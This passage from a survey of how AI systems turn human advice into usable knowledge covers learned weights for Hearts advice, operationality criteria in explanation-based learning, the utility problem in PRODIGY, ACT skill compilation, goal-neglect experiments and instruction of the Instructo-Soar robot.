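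This second kind of advice was clearly useful, but it didn't specify how a program should use it. An opponent's void in clubs is a reason not to lead clubs if the goal is to avoid points, but a reason to lead them if the goal is to collect points. FOO had determined whether the opponent was void, but not how a program should act on that information.

The move-selection advice was also incomplete in that each piece suggests a set of cards, and these sets may have nothing in common, overlap, or fit one inside another. For example, the careful version of "flush the queen", which requires a spade lower than the queen, suggests only cards that the simple version also suggests. If a player is void in the suit led and has only diamonds left, "get void in diamonds" suggests every legal card. Fürnkranz and colleagues concluded that the advice as a whole is better understood as a generator of plausible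 moves than as a way to choose the best one.

The simplest way to turn the advice into a program that plays Hearts is to have it count votes. Each card gets one vote for every piece of advice that suggests it, and the program plays the card with the most votes, breaking ties at random. The program does not use the 17 descriptions of the game, because there is no obvious way to convert them into votes.

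Giving each version one vote, however, weights the pieces of advice unequally. "Avoid taking points" and "flush the queen" each appear in two versions, so a card can get two votes for following either one. "Get the lead" appears once, so it can add only one vote. This difference comes from how many versions of each piece happened to be in Mostow's appendix, and the advisor never said that getting the lead mattered half as much as avoiding points.

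### Learning the priorities

Fürnkranz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find better priorities. Their program gives each piece of move-selection advice a weight, which can change with the state of the game. For each card, it adds up the weights of the advice that suggests playing it, then plays the card with the highest total.

Suppose the program is about to lead and four pieces of advice apply: the simple version of "flush the queen" (weight 0.6), the careful version (0.7), "get void in spades" (0.5) and "get void in diamonds" (0.8). The jack of spades fits the first three, so its total is 1.8. The ace of spades is higher than the queen, so it does not fit the careful version, and its total is 1.1. The five of diamonds fits only the last, so its total is 0.8. The program leads the jack, although the piece of advice with the highest weight favored a diamond.

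When the researchers had the program follow only the piece of advice with the highest weight, it played worse. They suspected this was because the weights of different pieces depend on one another. Adding the weights takes more of the advice into account, but still gives extra influence to pieces that overlap.

The weights come from a rule much like the Q-learning correction described earlier:

w(t) ← w(t) + α [ w(t+1) − w(t) ]

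Here w(t) is the weight of a piece of advice in the state before one trick, and w(t+1) is its weight in the state before the next. If "get the lead" has a weight of 0.5 before one trick and 0.3 before the next, and α is 0.1, the program lowers the first weight to 0.48. It adjusts only the weights of advice that suggested the card it played. After the last trick, it adjusts the weights toward the final result, converted from points to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Over many games, each weight should approximate how well the program will do if it follows that piece of advice in that state.

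One version of the program stored its weights in a table and used a reduced set of descriptions to keep the number of states small. The reduced set left out the card counts and merged the two ways of detecting void opponents. This left nine yes-or-no facts, one about the queen and eight about whether each of the two opponents was void in each suit, which give 2^9, or 512, possible states. Each state had a weight for each of nine pieces of move-selection advice, so the program had 4,608 weights to learn. Another version used a neural network that took all 17 descriptions as input and produced nine weights.

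Learning weights by state can supply some of the conditions that the advice left out, such as the exception to "flush the queen" for a player who holds the queen. The program's description of the queen is true both when the player holds it and when someone has already played it. The program could therefore learn a separate, lower weight for leading spades when this description is true, based on the points it takes after such leads.

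### The tournaments

The researchers alternated between training the program for 1,000 games and testing it for 1,000 games with its weights frozen. They first trained the table version against two players who chose legal cards at random. Its weights started out equal, so at first it played just like the voting player. After 1,000 games of training, it played worse than the voting player. It then improved steadily, overtook the voting player and reached its best performance after about 10,000 games. The neural network learned more slowly and ended up slightly better.

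The main comparison used three copies of the neural network, which started from different random weights and trained against one another. Each copy then played a tournament of 100,000 games against one voting player and one random player. The table gives the average points per game, and lower scores are better.

| Player | First tournament | Second tournament | Third tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
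| Learner | 3.86 | 3.45 | 3.59 |
| Voting player | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.26 |
| Random player | 6.90 | 7.22 | 6.97 |

All three learners beat the voting player, taking between 7 and 21 percent fewer points. Over 100,000 games, the luck of the deal is very unlikely to explain even the smallest difference. The result supports the view that FOO's output lacked useful information about priorities, and that a program can learn some of it from experience.

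The table also shows how well FOO's output worked without any learning. The voting player took about 2.7 to 2.9 fewer points per game than the random player, and the learners took 0.3 to 0.9 fewer than the voting player. Most of the learners' advantage over random play therefore came from the advice itself, even with crude priorities. This is probably the best evidence that Mostow's transformations preserved a good part of the advice's purpose.

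The size of the learners' advantage is harder to interpret. The players in a game divide the same points among themselves, so one player's mistakes improve another's results. In a separate test against two voting players, the one who played after the learner did substantially worse than the one who played before it. The learner had apparently learned to exploit mistakes that depended on where its opponents sat. In the tournaments, the two opponents changed seats halfway through to even this out. No human players or purpose-built Hearts programs took part, and the researchers were not trying to build a strong player, so the scores give little idea of how well the learners would do against strong opponents.

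Different versions of the program, trained with different partners, all reached about the same best performance. Fürnkranz and colleagues took this as a sign that the advice limits how much a program can improve, however well it learns to use that advice. That is plausible, but all the versions also shared a method of adding up weights and much the same descriptions of the game, either of which could have set the limit. Some of the neural networks became slightly worse after reaching their best performance, and the researchers could not explain why.

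### The missing advice about shooting the moon

The advice did not cover shooting the moon or capturing the jack of diamonds. Both affected the scores, so the learning program received a reward when it happened to do either. "Get the lead" could have served as a rough substitute for advice about shooting the moon, since a player who keeps winning tricks will collect points, but the program would have had to raise the weight of that advice at the right moment and lower the weight of "avoid taking points".

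The program could not recognize when to shoot the moon, because none of its 17 descriptions of the game recorded who had taken which points. These descriptions could be identical whether the program or an opponent had captured the queen of spades and eleven hearts, even though the program should try to take the last two hearts in the first case and usually should not in the second. It could learn only a single set of weights for both cases, and since shooting the moon is rare, those weights would mostly reflect ordinary play.

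This gap differs from the one in the advice about void suits, where the relevant facts were hidden in the opponents' hands and any substitute had to miss some cases. Here, everyone at the table can see who has taken which points, and a program could easily keep track of it. But none of the 11 pieces of advice referred to this information, so FOO had no reason to derive a test for it, and the learner had no state in which to store the exception.

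## Deciding when a description is operational

BAR used a person's labels to determine when to stop transforming a piece of advice. These labels marked the concepts that a Hearts player could evaluate or control. Any program that rewrites descriptions needs a test for when to stop, called an operationality criterion. Most of the debate about what the test should be took place in the 1980s, among researchers working on explanation-based learning, in which a program proves why one example fits a concept, then turns the conditions used in the proof into a general rule.

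Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, brought several such programs under one general description. They took the idea of operationality from Mostow's thesis, but their method starts from an example, whereas FOO worked on advice without looking at any particular hand. They agreed that in principle a program doesn't need an example. But without one, a program restating the definition of "cup" in terms of shape would in effect be designing every possible cup, including many that nobody will ever make. An example directs the program to a kind of cup that exists.

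### Proving that something is a cup

The cup problem comes from earlier work by Patrick Winston and colleagues. The program starts with a definition of the goal concept, cup, as any open vessel that is stable and liftable. This definition describes what a cup does, but the program has to help a vision system recognize cups, and that system has only descriptions of objects and their parts.

The training example is a single cup, OBJ1. It belongs to Edgar, has a certain color and is light. It also has a handle, a flat bottom and a concavity that points upward. The program's general knowledge, called the domain theory, consists of three rules:

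```
light and has a handle              → liftable
has a flat bottom                   → stable
has an upward-pointing concavity    → open vessel
```

The operationality criterion limits the learned definition to the structural features found in descriptions of examples, such as "light", "handle" and "flat".

The program first proves that OBJ1 is a cup. OBJ1 is liftable because it is light and has a handle, stable because its bottom is flat, and an open vessel because of its concavity. The program then works back through the proof to find the general conditions under which every step would still hold. Here that simply means replacing OBJ1 with a variable, x:

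```
x is light, has a handle, has a flat bottom
and has an upward-pointing concavity    → x is a cup
```

The generalization omits Edgar and the color because the proof never used them. A program that looked only for what cups have in common might need examples with many different owners and colors before it could ignore them.

Some proofs yield more than a list of features. In another of the paper's examples, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. Its training example is a box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on an end table, and its domain theory gives end tables a default weight of 5. The program learns that x can go on an end table if x's volume times its density is less than 5. That product came from the proof step that calculated the box's weight, and nobody had suggested it as a feature.

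The learned rule usually covers fewer cases than the original concept. A paper cup without a handle is a cup by the functional definition, but it does not match the rule, because the one proof the program constructed relied on a handle.

### Where the proof may stop

Without an operationality criterion, the program would have nothing to learn, because the original definition would already be a correct answer. The criterion determines how far the program has to go down each branch of the proof. Braverman and Russell (1988) called the dividing line the boundary of operationality. The table shows how the rule for cups changes if the vision system can check more of the concepts in the proof directly.

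| What the system can check | Learned conditions for a cup |
|---|---|
| Structural features only | Light, handle, flat bottom, upward-pointing concavity |
| Also "stable" | Light, handle, stable, upward-pointing concavity |
| Also "stable" and "liftable" | Liftable, stable, upward-pointing concavity |
| Also "open vessel" | Liftable, stable, open vessel |

The second rule would accept a cup that stands on three short legs, and the third would accept the paper cup. The last rule is the original definition. Each step down the table makes the rule more general but leaves more work for the system that applies it.

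A stricter criterion can prevent learning altogether. Mitchell and colleagues treat "light" as a structural feature, but a camera cannot measure weight. If the criterion excluded lightness, the program would need a rule for inferring it from something visible, such as thin paper walls. The domain theory has no such rule, so the program could not complete a proof using only permitted terms.

Segre (1987), in *On the Operationality/Generality Trade-Off in Explanation-Based Learning*, measured both sides of this trade-off in ARMS, a program that learned robot assembly tasks. A detailed rule is quick to follow but fits few situations, while a general one fits more but leaves the robot to work out the details each time.

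Detailed rules are not always efficient, however. *Explanation-Based Learning: An Alternative View* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986) describes a robot arm that learns to build a miniature bench by watching someone place one piece on top of another. The demonstrator lifts the piece straight up, moves it across in a straight line, rotates it and lowers it. A rule that preserves the proof also preserves all four movements, although one more efficient movement could replace the first three.

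DeJong and Mooney saw the same fault in a program that learned about kidnapping from a story. The kidnapper telephones the victim's father to demand a ransom. Because the call is part of the proof that the plan works, the method of Mitchell and colleagues would produce a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone. But the father only needs to learn of the demand, and a letter would do as well. DeJong and Mooney's method prunes the proof, removing "telephone" and keeping the more general "communicate". The program can then choose a means of communication when it uses the concept.

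### Problems with a fixed list

Mitchell and colleagues' criterion was a list of permitted predicates, made up of those used to describe the examples and some others that are easy to evaluate. DeJong and Mooney objected that nobody had explained how to choose the others or how easy to evaluate they had to be, which left the criterion too vague to execute.

They also argued that the difficulty of a test depends on the whole statement and not just its predicate. The predicate "provable" is easy to test for "2 + 2 = 4", but in 1986 nobody knew whether it held for Fermat's last theorem. Excluding every predicate that is sometimes hard to test would be too restrictive, because even "volume" is hard to work out for an irregular solid.

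DeJong and Mooney proposed calling a goal operational if the program already has a schema for it, meaning a stored general plan that it can adapt to the situation. More goals therefore become operational as the program learns. Once it has a schema for capturing someone, for example, a later proof can stop at "capture" without spelling out how. This removes the need for a list of operational goals, but having a plan for a goal does not guarantee that the plan will take little effort to carry out in every case.

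*Reasoning About Operationality for Explanation-Based Learning* (Hirsh, 1988) addresses the variation between cases more directly. Hirsh's program, ROE, proves that the predicates in a learned rule are operational for the training example. It then generalizes this proof and adds the conditions it finds to the rule. For example, a rule that uses volume might include the condition that the object is a box of known dimensions.

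None of these criteria can make up for a bad definition. DeJong and Mooney imagine a cup with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail. It is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing concavity, so it satisfies the learned rule, but a hand holding the handle gets in the way of drinking. The original definition omitted drinking. Adding it would not be enough, because the program would also have to detect that lifting the cup this way interferes with drinking from it. Checking for every such conflict in advance would take far too long. DeJong and Mooney suggest waiting for a failure and using the proof to find the step responsible, much as Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow had proposed for advice that led to surprises.

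### Executable and useful

By the late 1980s researchers were using "operational" in two senses. In *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge*, Gruber (1989) distinguishes making advice executable, which was Mostow's aim, from making it more useful, which was the aim of Richard Keller, one of the cup paper's three authors.

A description is executable if the learner can carry it out, but its usefulness depends on the results. Dietterich and Bennett point out that in explanation-based learning the goal concept is normally executable from the start, given enough time, because the program can test it by constructing a proof. Learning is supposed to make the test faster. FOO had a different problem, because the rules of Hearts don't let a player look at an opponent's cards, however much time the player has.

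An executable rule can be useless or harmful. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich reports an example of Keller's from LEX2, a program that learns which steps to take in solving integrals. From the integral of 5x, LEX2 learns to move a constant outside the integral sign whenever there is one. The rule uses only features that the program can easily recognize. But if the program follows this rule to integrate 0x², it integrates x² and multiplies the result by zero, instead of immediately simplifying the expression to zero.

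Advice can also contain useful information that the learner cannot use. A physician whom Gruber's colleagues interviewed for a diagnostic program recommended doing "the cheap, quick tests first" and protecting the patient against dangerous diseases. To follow this advice, the program also needed to know what each test would achieve, when to suspect a dangerous disease, and how to balance a test's cost against its speed and the value of its result.

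Keller's definition, published in 1987 and 1988, counts a description as operational only if the program that performs the task can use it and using it improves that program's performance. Someone therefore has to specify what counts as an improvement. Keller's program MetaLEX received an explicit objective, such as minimizing the time spent on calculus problems, and a description of the problem solver it was to improve. Dietterich and Bennett report that MetaLEX made its problem solver very fast on most problems but unable to solve some others. Whether that is an improvement depends on which problems come up and how much the failures matter.

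Dietterich and Bennett concluded that almost anything could affect whether a description was operational in this broader sense. At a symposium in 1988, Sridhar Mahadevan asked the audience to name a factor that could not, and nobody answered. Dietterich and Bennett suggested talking instead about improving a problem solver, and stating each time what counts as improvement, much as programmers now give coding agents a suite of tests to pass. This is clearer, but it doesn't settle whose standard to use for advice. A Hearts program could lower its average score by ignoring its advisor, and that would count as improvement if the standard were based only on points.

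### Rules that cost more than they save

Making a rule useful turned out to be harder than expressing it in simple terms. A program has to check whether a rule's conditions hold before applying it, and the check takes time even when they don't. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated that applying such rules must save more time in total than the program spends testing whether they apply. Otherwise, learning makes the program slower, which is known as the utility problem.

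Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, but applies to only one decision in 20, for an average saving of 2.5 milliseconds per decision. If checking its conditions takes 4 milliseconds every time, learning the rule slows the program by an average of 1.5 milliseconds per decision. The rule's wording doesn't show this, because the result depends on how often the rule applies.

Steven Minton studied the problem using PRODIGY, a general problem-solving program. PRODIGY searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and at each point decides which partial solution to extend, which goal to work on, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. After working on a problem, it picks out instructive decisions and explains, for example, why one choice succeeded or why another was bound to fail. It learns rules for making similar decisions from these explanations, then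 simplifies the rules so that they take less computation to check.

According to *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which covers Minton's 1988 book about his work on PRODIGY, Minton replaced the usual list of permitted predicates with a measurement of whether each rule was worth keeping. PRODIGY monitored each new rule while solving problems and discarded it if checking the rule took more effort, by its estimate, than the rule saved. It typically kept only about 20 percent of the rules it generated, even though all of them were supposed to be correct consequences of what the program knew.

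Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The program first learned rules from selected training problems, then solved more problems to find out which rules were worthwhile. Finally, it solved test problems of gradually increasing difficulty without further learning. The learned rules made it two to three times as fast, close to the improvement from handwritten rules. Simplifying rules and discarding rules were both critical to this result.

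The experiment makes a good case for measuring rules instead of trusting their form, but the conditions were favorable. Minton ordered the training problems by difficulty because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple problems, and Zito-Wolf would have liked to see how much this mattered. The three domains were small artificial worlds. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so good rules should help more as problems get harder, but the results did not clearly show this.

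Zito-Wolf also notes that PRODIGY can credit poor rules with savings that come from good ones, so its measurements of both may be wrong. A later system, *COMPOSER*, built on PRODIGY's learning method but changed how it gathered statistics and adopted rules. It used hill climbing, which makes a series of small changes to a set of rules and keeps those that help. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, looked at the rules themselves, since a single rule can take so much computation to check that it slows down the whole system.

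Measuring utility has a further drawback for advice: it requires a stream of problems. If an advisor warns a program about a rare disaster, checking for it might take time on every decision and bring no benefit in a thousand trials. PRODIGY's test would then discard the warning, even if the disaster were to occur on the next trial.

### What the learner already knew

Dietterich argued that explanation-based learning adds no knowledge. His argument, first published in 1986, relies on Allen Newell's idea of the knowledge level, at which one describes a system by its goals and knowledge and predicts that it will act accordingly. To find out what a program knows, Dietterich imagines giving it unlimited time and memory before it acts. If its behavior under those conditions changes over time, it has learned something at the knowledge level.

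By this test, the stacking program learns nothing. Before it processes the example of the box on the end table, it can already construct a proof to determine whether one object can safely go on another. Afterward it gives the same answers, only faster. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning, because only the program's internal workings have changed.

Mitchell and colleagues had anticipated the point and found it true but "somewhat misleading". Anyone who knows the rules of chess knows in principle how to play perfectly, since the best strategy follows from the rules, but that is little help to a beginner. Dietterich's argument shows that an explanation-based learning program can't discover anything its domain theory doesn't already imply. It doesn't show that such learning is unimportant, because his imaginary unlimited computer leaves out what makes chess hard to learn.

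Advice is different because it comes from outside the program. Dietterich's example is a program in the logic programming language Prolog that contains the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. It cannot derive whether Homer is mortal until someone adds that Homer is a man. Because more computation alone would not have produced that answer, the program has learned at the knowledge level, even though it only accepted a sentence and drew a conclusion.

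Some advice gives a program new information, such as "the player on your left always holds on to the queen of spades" in Hearts, or a user's picture of how a dashboard should look. But "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left" follows largely from the rules of Hearts and the goal of avoiding points. A program with unlimited time could work out most of it, although the best lead also depends on how the opponents tend to play. For a real program, such advice is valuable mainly because it replaces a great deal of computation.

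Even advice that follows from known rules can convey a preference. Dietterich describes LEAP, a program that observes engineers designing computer chips. LEAP can already prove which design steps are legal, and it uses explanation-based learning to turn the steps it observes into general rules. It then prefers those steps to other legal ones, assuming that the engineers chose them because they were good. LEAP could not prove this assumption, but relying on it is how the program learns to produce designs that are good as well as legal.

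Converting advice is separate from receiving it. Dietterich cites FOO as a source of methods for symbol-level learning. That label fits the steps in which FOO preserved the meaning of the advice, but not the steps in which it approximated the advice, because those would change how a player acts even if the player had unlimited time.

Dietterich extended his argument to chunking, which the problem-solving system Soar uses to store generalized results of its own work. Chunking alone only makes Soar faster, but if Soar also accepts outside information, chunking can help it remember what people tell it.

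## Turning instructions into skill through practice

Soar's chunking comes from psychology, where researchers used the idea to explain how people improve with practice. Several theories of human skill describe learning from instructions in much the same way. The learner first stores an instruction as a fact and consults it one step at a time to work out what to do. With repeated use, the learner builds rules that lead straight to the action. In these theories, the learner converts the instruction by acting on it, whereas FOO and BAR converted advice before anyone acted on it.

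The psychologist John Anderson developed one of the best-known versions, ACT, from the 1970s onward. ACT separates declarative knowledge, which consists of facts, from procedural knowledge, which consists of production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

### From a remembered sentence to a rule

*Acquisition of Problem-Solving Skill* (Anderson, Greeno and colleagues, 1980) applied ACT to school geometry. The main subject was a 14-year-old who read a textbook and worked through its problems aloud, in 30 sessions over two months. Students applied a newly read postulate slowly, often reciting or rereading it, and matched it to the problem a fragment at a time. After enough use they stopped reciting, and an observer could no longer make out separate steps.

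One of the postulates is side-angle-side. It says that two triangles are congruent (the same size and shape) if two sides and the angle between them in one triangle match two sides and the angle between them in the other. ACT stores this as a list. Eight background statements identify the sides and angles, three hypotheses state which of them must match, and a conclusion states that the triangles are congruent. At first, ACT applies the list using general rules that would work for any postulate stored in this form:

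1. If the goal is to prove a statement, and a stored postulate has that statement as its conclusion, set out to match the postulate's background and then prove its hypotheses.
2. If the goal is to match a set of statements, start with the first.
3. If the problem contains a match for the current statement, go on to the next.
4. If the last statement has been matched, go on to the next goal.

Two processes turn this into a skill. The first, composition, merges rules that fire one after another. The merged rule keeps their conditions, except those an earlier rule in the sequence brought about, and drops any temporary goal that the sequence both sets and completes. Merging the first three rules gives a rule that finds a relevant postulate and matches its first background statement in one step. But the student still has to retrieve the postulate from long-term memory and hold it in mind, which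 limits how large a merged rule can grow.

Proceduralization removes the retrieval by writing what the student retrieved into the rule itself. The condition "a stored postulate has that statement as its conclusion" becomes "the goal is to prove that triangle XYZ is congruent to triangle UVW". With less to hold in mind, composition can go further, and the two processes eventually produce this rule:

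```
IF   the goal is to prove triangle XYZ congruent to triangle UVW
     and s1 and s2 are sides of XYZ, with angle A1 between them
     and s3 and s4 are sides of UVW, with angle A2 between them
THEN set as subgoals to prove that
     s1 is congruent to s3, s2 to s4, and A1 to A2
```

A student with this rule no longer needs to remember the postulate to use it. But the rule works only backward, from the goal of proving two triangles congruent. To reason forward from the given facts, the student still has to recall the postulate itself. McCarthy had described the same trade-off between declarative sentences and commands. ACT's learner starts with declarative sentences and gradually acquires commands, but only the ones that practice calls for. Anderson and colleagues cite Greeno and Magone's finding that students who were fairly good at constructing proofs made gross errors when checking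 proofs, which they had not practiced.

The geometry work shows that ACT's processes can produce a plausible rule from a stored postulate. It is weaker evidence that students' minds work this way, because the researchers simulated only parts of a student's learning. They also disagreed among themselves about whether problem-solving knowledge always begins in declarative form.

### Practice in one direction

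People get faster at almost anything they practice, and the improvement usually follows a power law, in which each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion. Someone who takes 20 seconds on the first attempt and 16 on the second should take about 12.8 on the fourth and 10.2 on the eighth. Composition predicts a speed-up, but so do other theories. A sharper test is possible because ACT's rules work in only one direction, so practice in one direction should do little for the other.

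Anderson and Jon Fincham ran such a test in 1994. Participants memorized eight facts about when people practiced different sports. One fact was that the first of two skydiving sessions was at 5 p.m. on a Saturday and the second at 4 p.m. on the Monday. Each fact was an example of a rule. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier. Participants then saw one time from a new pair of sessions and had to give the other. If the first skydiving session was on Friday at 3, the second was on Sunday at 2. After 40 or more trials in a single direction, such as from the first time to the second, people were faster and more accurate in that direction than in reverse.

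Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, tracked how this difference developed. In their first experiment, 28 students practiced eight rules over four days. They used every rule in one direction from the start, and each day they began using two more in reverse. On the last day, students showed no difference between directions on the rules they had begun reversing early. On the rules they had begun reversing on the third or fourth day, they were 0.39 seconds slower in reverse and made errors 2.8 percentage points more often. In a second experiment, 22 students practiced for five days and did twice as much each day. The gap was 0.60 seconds for the rules they began reversing last.

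The timing also supports ACT's declarative stage. When the researchers asked some participants how they had solved each problem, they mostly said, even on the first day, that they had used a rule, although the difference between directions had not yet appeared. They had probably put the rule into words, such as "two days later and one hour earlier", which can be used equally well in both directions. These reports are not very reliable, since one participant claimed to have used an example on every trial for four days and another claimed never to have used one.

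The 0.60-second gap is modest, given that answers in the second experiment took about eight seconds on average. Participants learned each rule from a memorized example, so the results bear on how people compile a rule they already have, and only indirectly on how they take an instruction from someone else.

### Learning from examples

In 1988 Gordon Logan proposed a rival theory with the reverse order, in which people begin with a general procedure and gradually remember the answers to particular problems, until recalling an answer is faster than computing it. Someone who has often worked out that the letter three places after D is G simply remembers "D, 3, G". People can also use that memory to solve the problem in reverse. In an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, people who had practiced a few such problems quickly answered the reversed versions, such as which letter comes three places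 before G.

Anderson and colleagues found signs of both kinds of learning. In their second experiment, participants took an average of 7.74 seconds to answer problems that came up repeatedly and 8.01 seconds to answer problems that did not repeat within a day. They concluded that people move through four overlapping stages: reasoning by analogy from a studied example, using a rule they can state, using a compiled rule, and recalling specific answers. This is a sensible reading of the data, though it means giving up the simpler idea of a single path from instruction to skill.

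Schoolchildren may learn some procedures with hardly any stated rules. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn (1985) observed that arithmetic textbooks consist mostly of worked examples and exercises, with very little explanation, partly because young children do not read well. He argued that children infer the procedure from the examples, and used their systematic errors, or "bugs", as evidence. An automated analysis of subtraction tests from thousands of students identified 76 different bugs.

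One of these bugs makes students always borrow from the leftmost column. On 365 − 109, they borrow from the hundreds instead of the tens and get 166 instead of 256. In a two-column problem such as 65 − 19, the leftmost column is also the correct one, so a child who has only seen borrowing in problems of that size can't tell the two rules apart. More practice on two-column problems would make a child with the wrong rule faster at applying it, but wouldn't expose the error.

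VanLehn chose arithmetic because its procedures mean almost nothing to most pupils, which kept their other knowledge out of the study. With advice in Hearts, by contrast, a player who understands why leading clubs is dangerous can reject some of the wrong generalizations. In *Feedback and Transfer*, Ohlsson compared instruction and practice more directly, using sequences of letters that followed a pattern. People could master the task either by being told the pattern or by practicing, but the two methods produced different profiles of solution times. Ohlsson concluded that the results did not fit the usual division between declarative and procedural knowledge.

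### Knowing a rule without following it

ACT assumes that a learner who remembers an instruction can at least follow it slowly. John Duncan and his colleagues studied people who could not. In goal neglect, a person can state a requirement of a task correctly but fails to meet it while performing the task. Neurologists had seen this in patients with major damage to the frontal lobes, and Duncan's group also found it in healthy people. (Language models can likewise state a rule that they then fail to act on.)

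*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment in which participants saw two digits, each surrounded by a colored shape. If the shapes matched in color or form, but not both, the participant had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If they matched in both or in neither, the participant had to do nothing. A common error was to repeatedly treat a double match as a single one, even though many of the people who did this could recite the correct rule afterward.

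One group had also received instructions for adding the digits when no shapes surrounded them. The experimenters told this group that such trials would not come up in the main part of the experiment, and none did. Both groups therefore performed the same task, but the people who had heard the extra instructions were much more likely to neglect a rule. Neglect thus depended on the complexity of the instructions rather than the complexity of the task.

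Bhandari and Duncan then asked whether all additional instructions harm performance equally. They gave 32 adults, aged 40 to 67, tasks with two separate parts. In one part, participants had to touch the box containing a lowercase letter. If a dot appeared beneath that box, as it did on a quarter of the trials, they had to touch the dot instead. More complex versions added rules for choosing which of four panels to look at first. Adding rules to one part of a task increased neglect in that part but not in the other. When people neglected a rule, the error developed and became stable over the first few trials.

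This last finding suggests that the fault arises when people first turn the instructions into behavior, not while they listen. They remember the instructions in full but build a simpler procedure from them, and later practice presumably strengthens that procedure. An advisor can therefore weaken a necessary instruction by adding an unnecessary one, especially if the two concern the same part of the task.

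Neglect is strongly related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) found that fluid intelligence correlated more strongly with the ability to follow new rules than with several standard tests of working memory. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people followed one rule at a time from a set of either two or four. They missed more targets with the larger set, although the task was equally complex at any given moment.

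*Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* used brain imaging to test the prediction that harder instructions cause errors by damaging the brain's record of the rules. It found no weakening of that record in one region of the prefrontal cortex, and suggests that people might retrieve the rules correctly and then fail to carry them out. This is only a possible explanation of a null result, but it fits with goal neglect, in which people can state the rules they fail to follow.

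### Impasses and chunks in Soar

Soar lets a machine compile its own experience. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes a program that works on a problem by applying operators, which are actions that change the problem's state, such as moves in chess. At each step, all the production rules that match the situation fire together and suggest what to do. If the rules don't determine a choice, Soar reaches an impasse. This can happen because there are no suggestions, because Soar cannot rank them, because they contradict one another, or because Soar has rejected every option.

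When Soar reaches an impasse, it sets a goal of resolving it and can use all its problem-solving methods to do so. If it succeeds, it creates a new rule, called a chunk, that links the relevant features of the original situation to the result. When a similar situation arises again, the chunk fires and the impasse does not occur. Unlike ACT's composition, which merges rules that happened to fire in sequence, chunking keeps only the features that the result depended on, which makes it a form of explanation-based learning.

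### Teaching a robot to pick up a block

In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Huffman and Laird added a human teacher to this process. Their 1995 program, Instructo-Soar, controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. When the robot reaches an impasse, it asks the teacher for help in English.

At first, the robot can perform only simple actions, such as moving to a table, raising its arm or closing its hand. When the teacher tells it to pick up the red block, it finds no operator for "pick up" and asks how to do it. The teacher tells it to move to the yellow table and then to move its arm above the block. The arm is too low, so the robot asks again, and the teacher tells it to raise its arm. The teacher then has it lower its arm, close its hand and raise its arm again, and says that the operation is finished.

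Memorizing these steps would be a poor way to learn. Huffman and Laird give the example of a robot that has to prop open an office door. The teacher tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. The robot has to learn that the object must be heavy enough to hold the door, which the teacher did not mention, and that it does not have to be red or a block.

Instructo-Soar finds the right conditions by explaining why each instruction works. It simulates the step and checks whether the predicted result leads to the goal. It cannot do this during the first lesson because it does not yet have the remaining steps or the goal of "pick up", so it stores the steps by rote and delays the explanation.

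At the end of the lesson, the robot guesses the goal by assuming that every change was intended: it is at a table, it is holding a block, and both its hand and the block are in the air. It shows this list to the teacher, who can remove the condition about being at the table. The robot can then replay the lesson internally and explain each step. From "move to the yellow table" it learns, roughly, that to pick up a small object it should move to the table the object is on, provided its hand is open. It drops the table's color and adds the requirement that the object be small because it knows that its hand cannot grasp large ones.

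The robot can explain the whole lesson immediately, pausing for about 11 seconds, or explain one step each time it repeats the task, pausing for about 2 seconds. The slower schedule works backward. On the second attempt the robot can explain only the last step, because that step leads directly to the goal. On the third it can explain the step before that, and so on. The resulting curve closely resembles the power law of human practice, with a correlation of 0.98 for each of two tasks.

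Under this schedule, the robot needs N attempts to learn the general form of a task with N steps. A teacher can reduce that number by dividing the task into subtasks, because the robot can then learn one step of each subtask on every attempt. If the steps form H levels of equal size, the number of attempts falls to H × N^(1/H), so nine steps in two levels take six attempts (2 × 3). When Huffman and Laird taught the robot to place one block to the left of another, a single sequence of nine instructions took nine attempts, while a version with subtasks used 13 instructions but took only six attempts. Dividing instructions into parts also helps Duncan's participants, though for different reasons.

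### When the robot cannot explain an instruction

Sometimes the robot lacks the knowledge that an explanation needs. What it does then depends on the kind of instruction.

When the robot is told "to turn on the light, push the red button", it imagines pushing the button, but the imagined light stays off because the robot does not know what the button does. The wording implies that one action should produce the result, so the robot guesses that pushing the button turns on the light and asks the teacher to confirm. It then proposes two conditions, that the light is off and that the light and the button are on the same table. The teacher has to add that only the red button works, because the robot missed this.

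When the robot is told never to grasp green blocks, it imagines grasping one, sees nothing wrong with the outcome and asks why. If the teacher says "Trust me", the robot learns only that holding a green block is bad. If the teacher says that green blocks are explosive, the robot connects the prohibition with what it already knows about explosions. Because it knows the reason for the advice, it also avoids blue blocks when it later hears that they are explosive.

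Even the explained prohibition doesn't always stop the robot in time. If a teacher leads the robot through the separate movements of grasping an explosive block without using the word "grasp", it closes its hand around the block, recognizes that it is in a bad state and opens the hand again. It learns to reject that movement only after making it. Huffman and Laird accepted this because checking every possible route to a bad state in advance would take too long, but an advisor who warns about explosives presumably wants the warning to work the first time.

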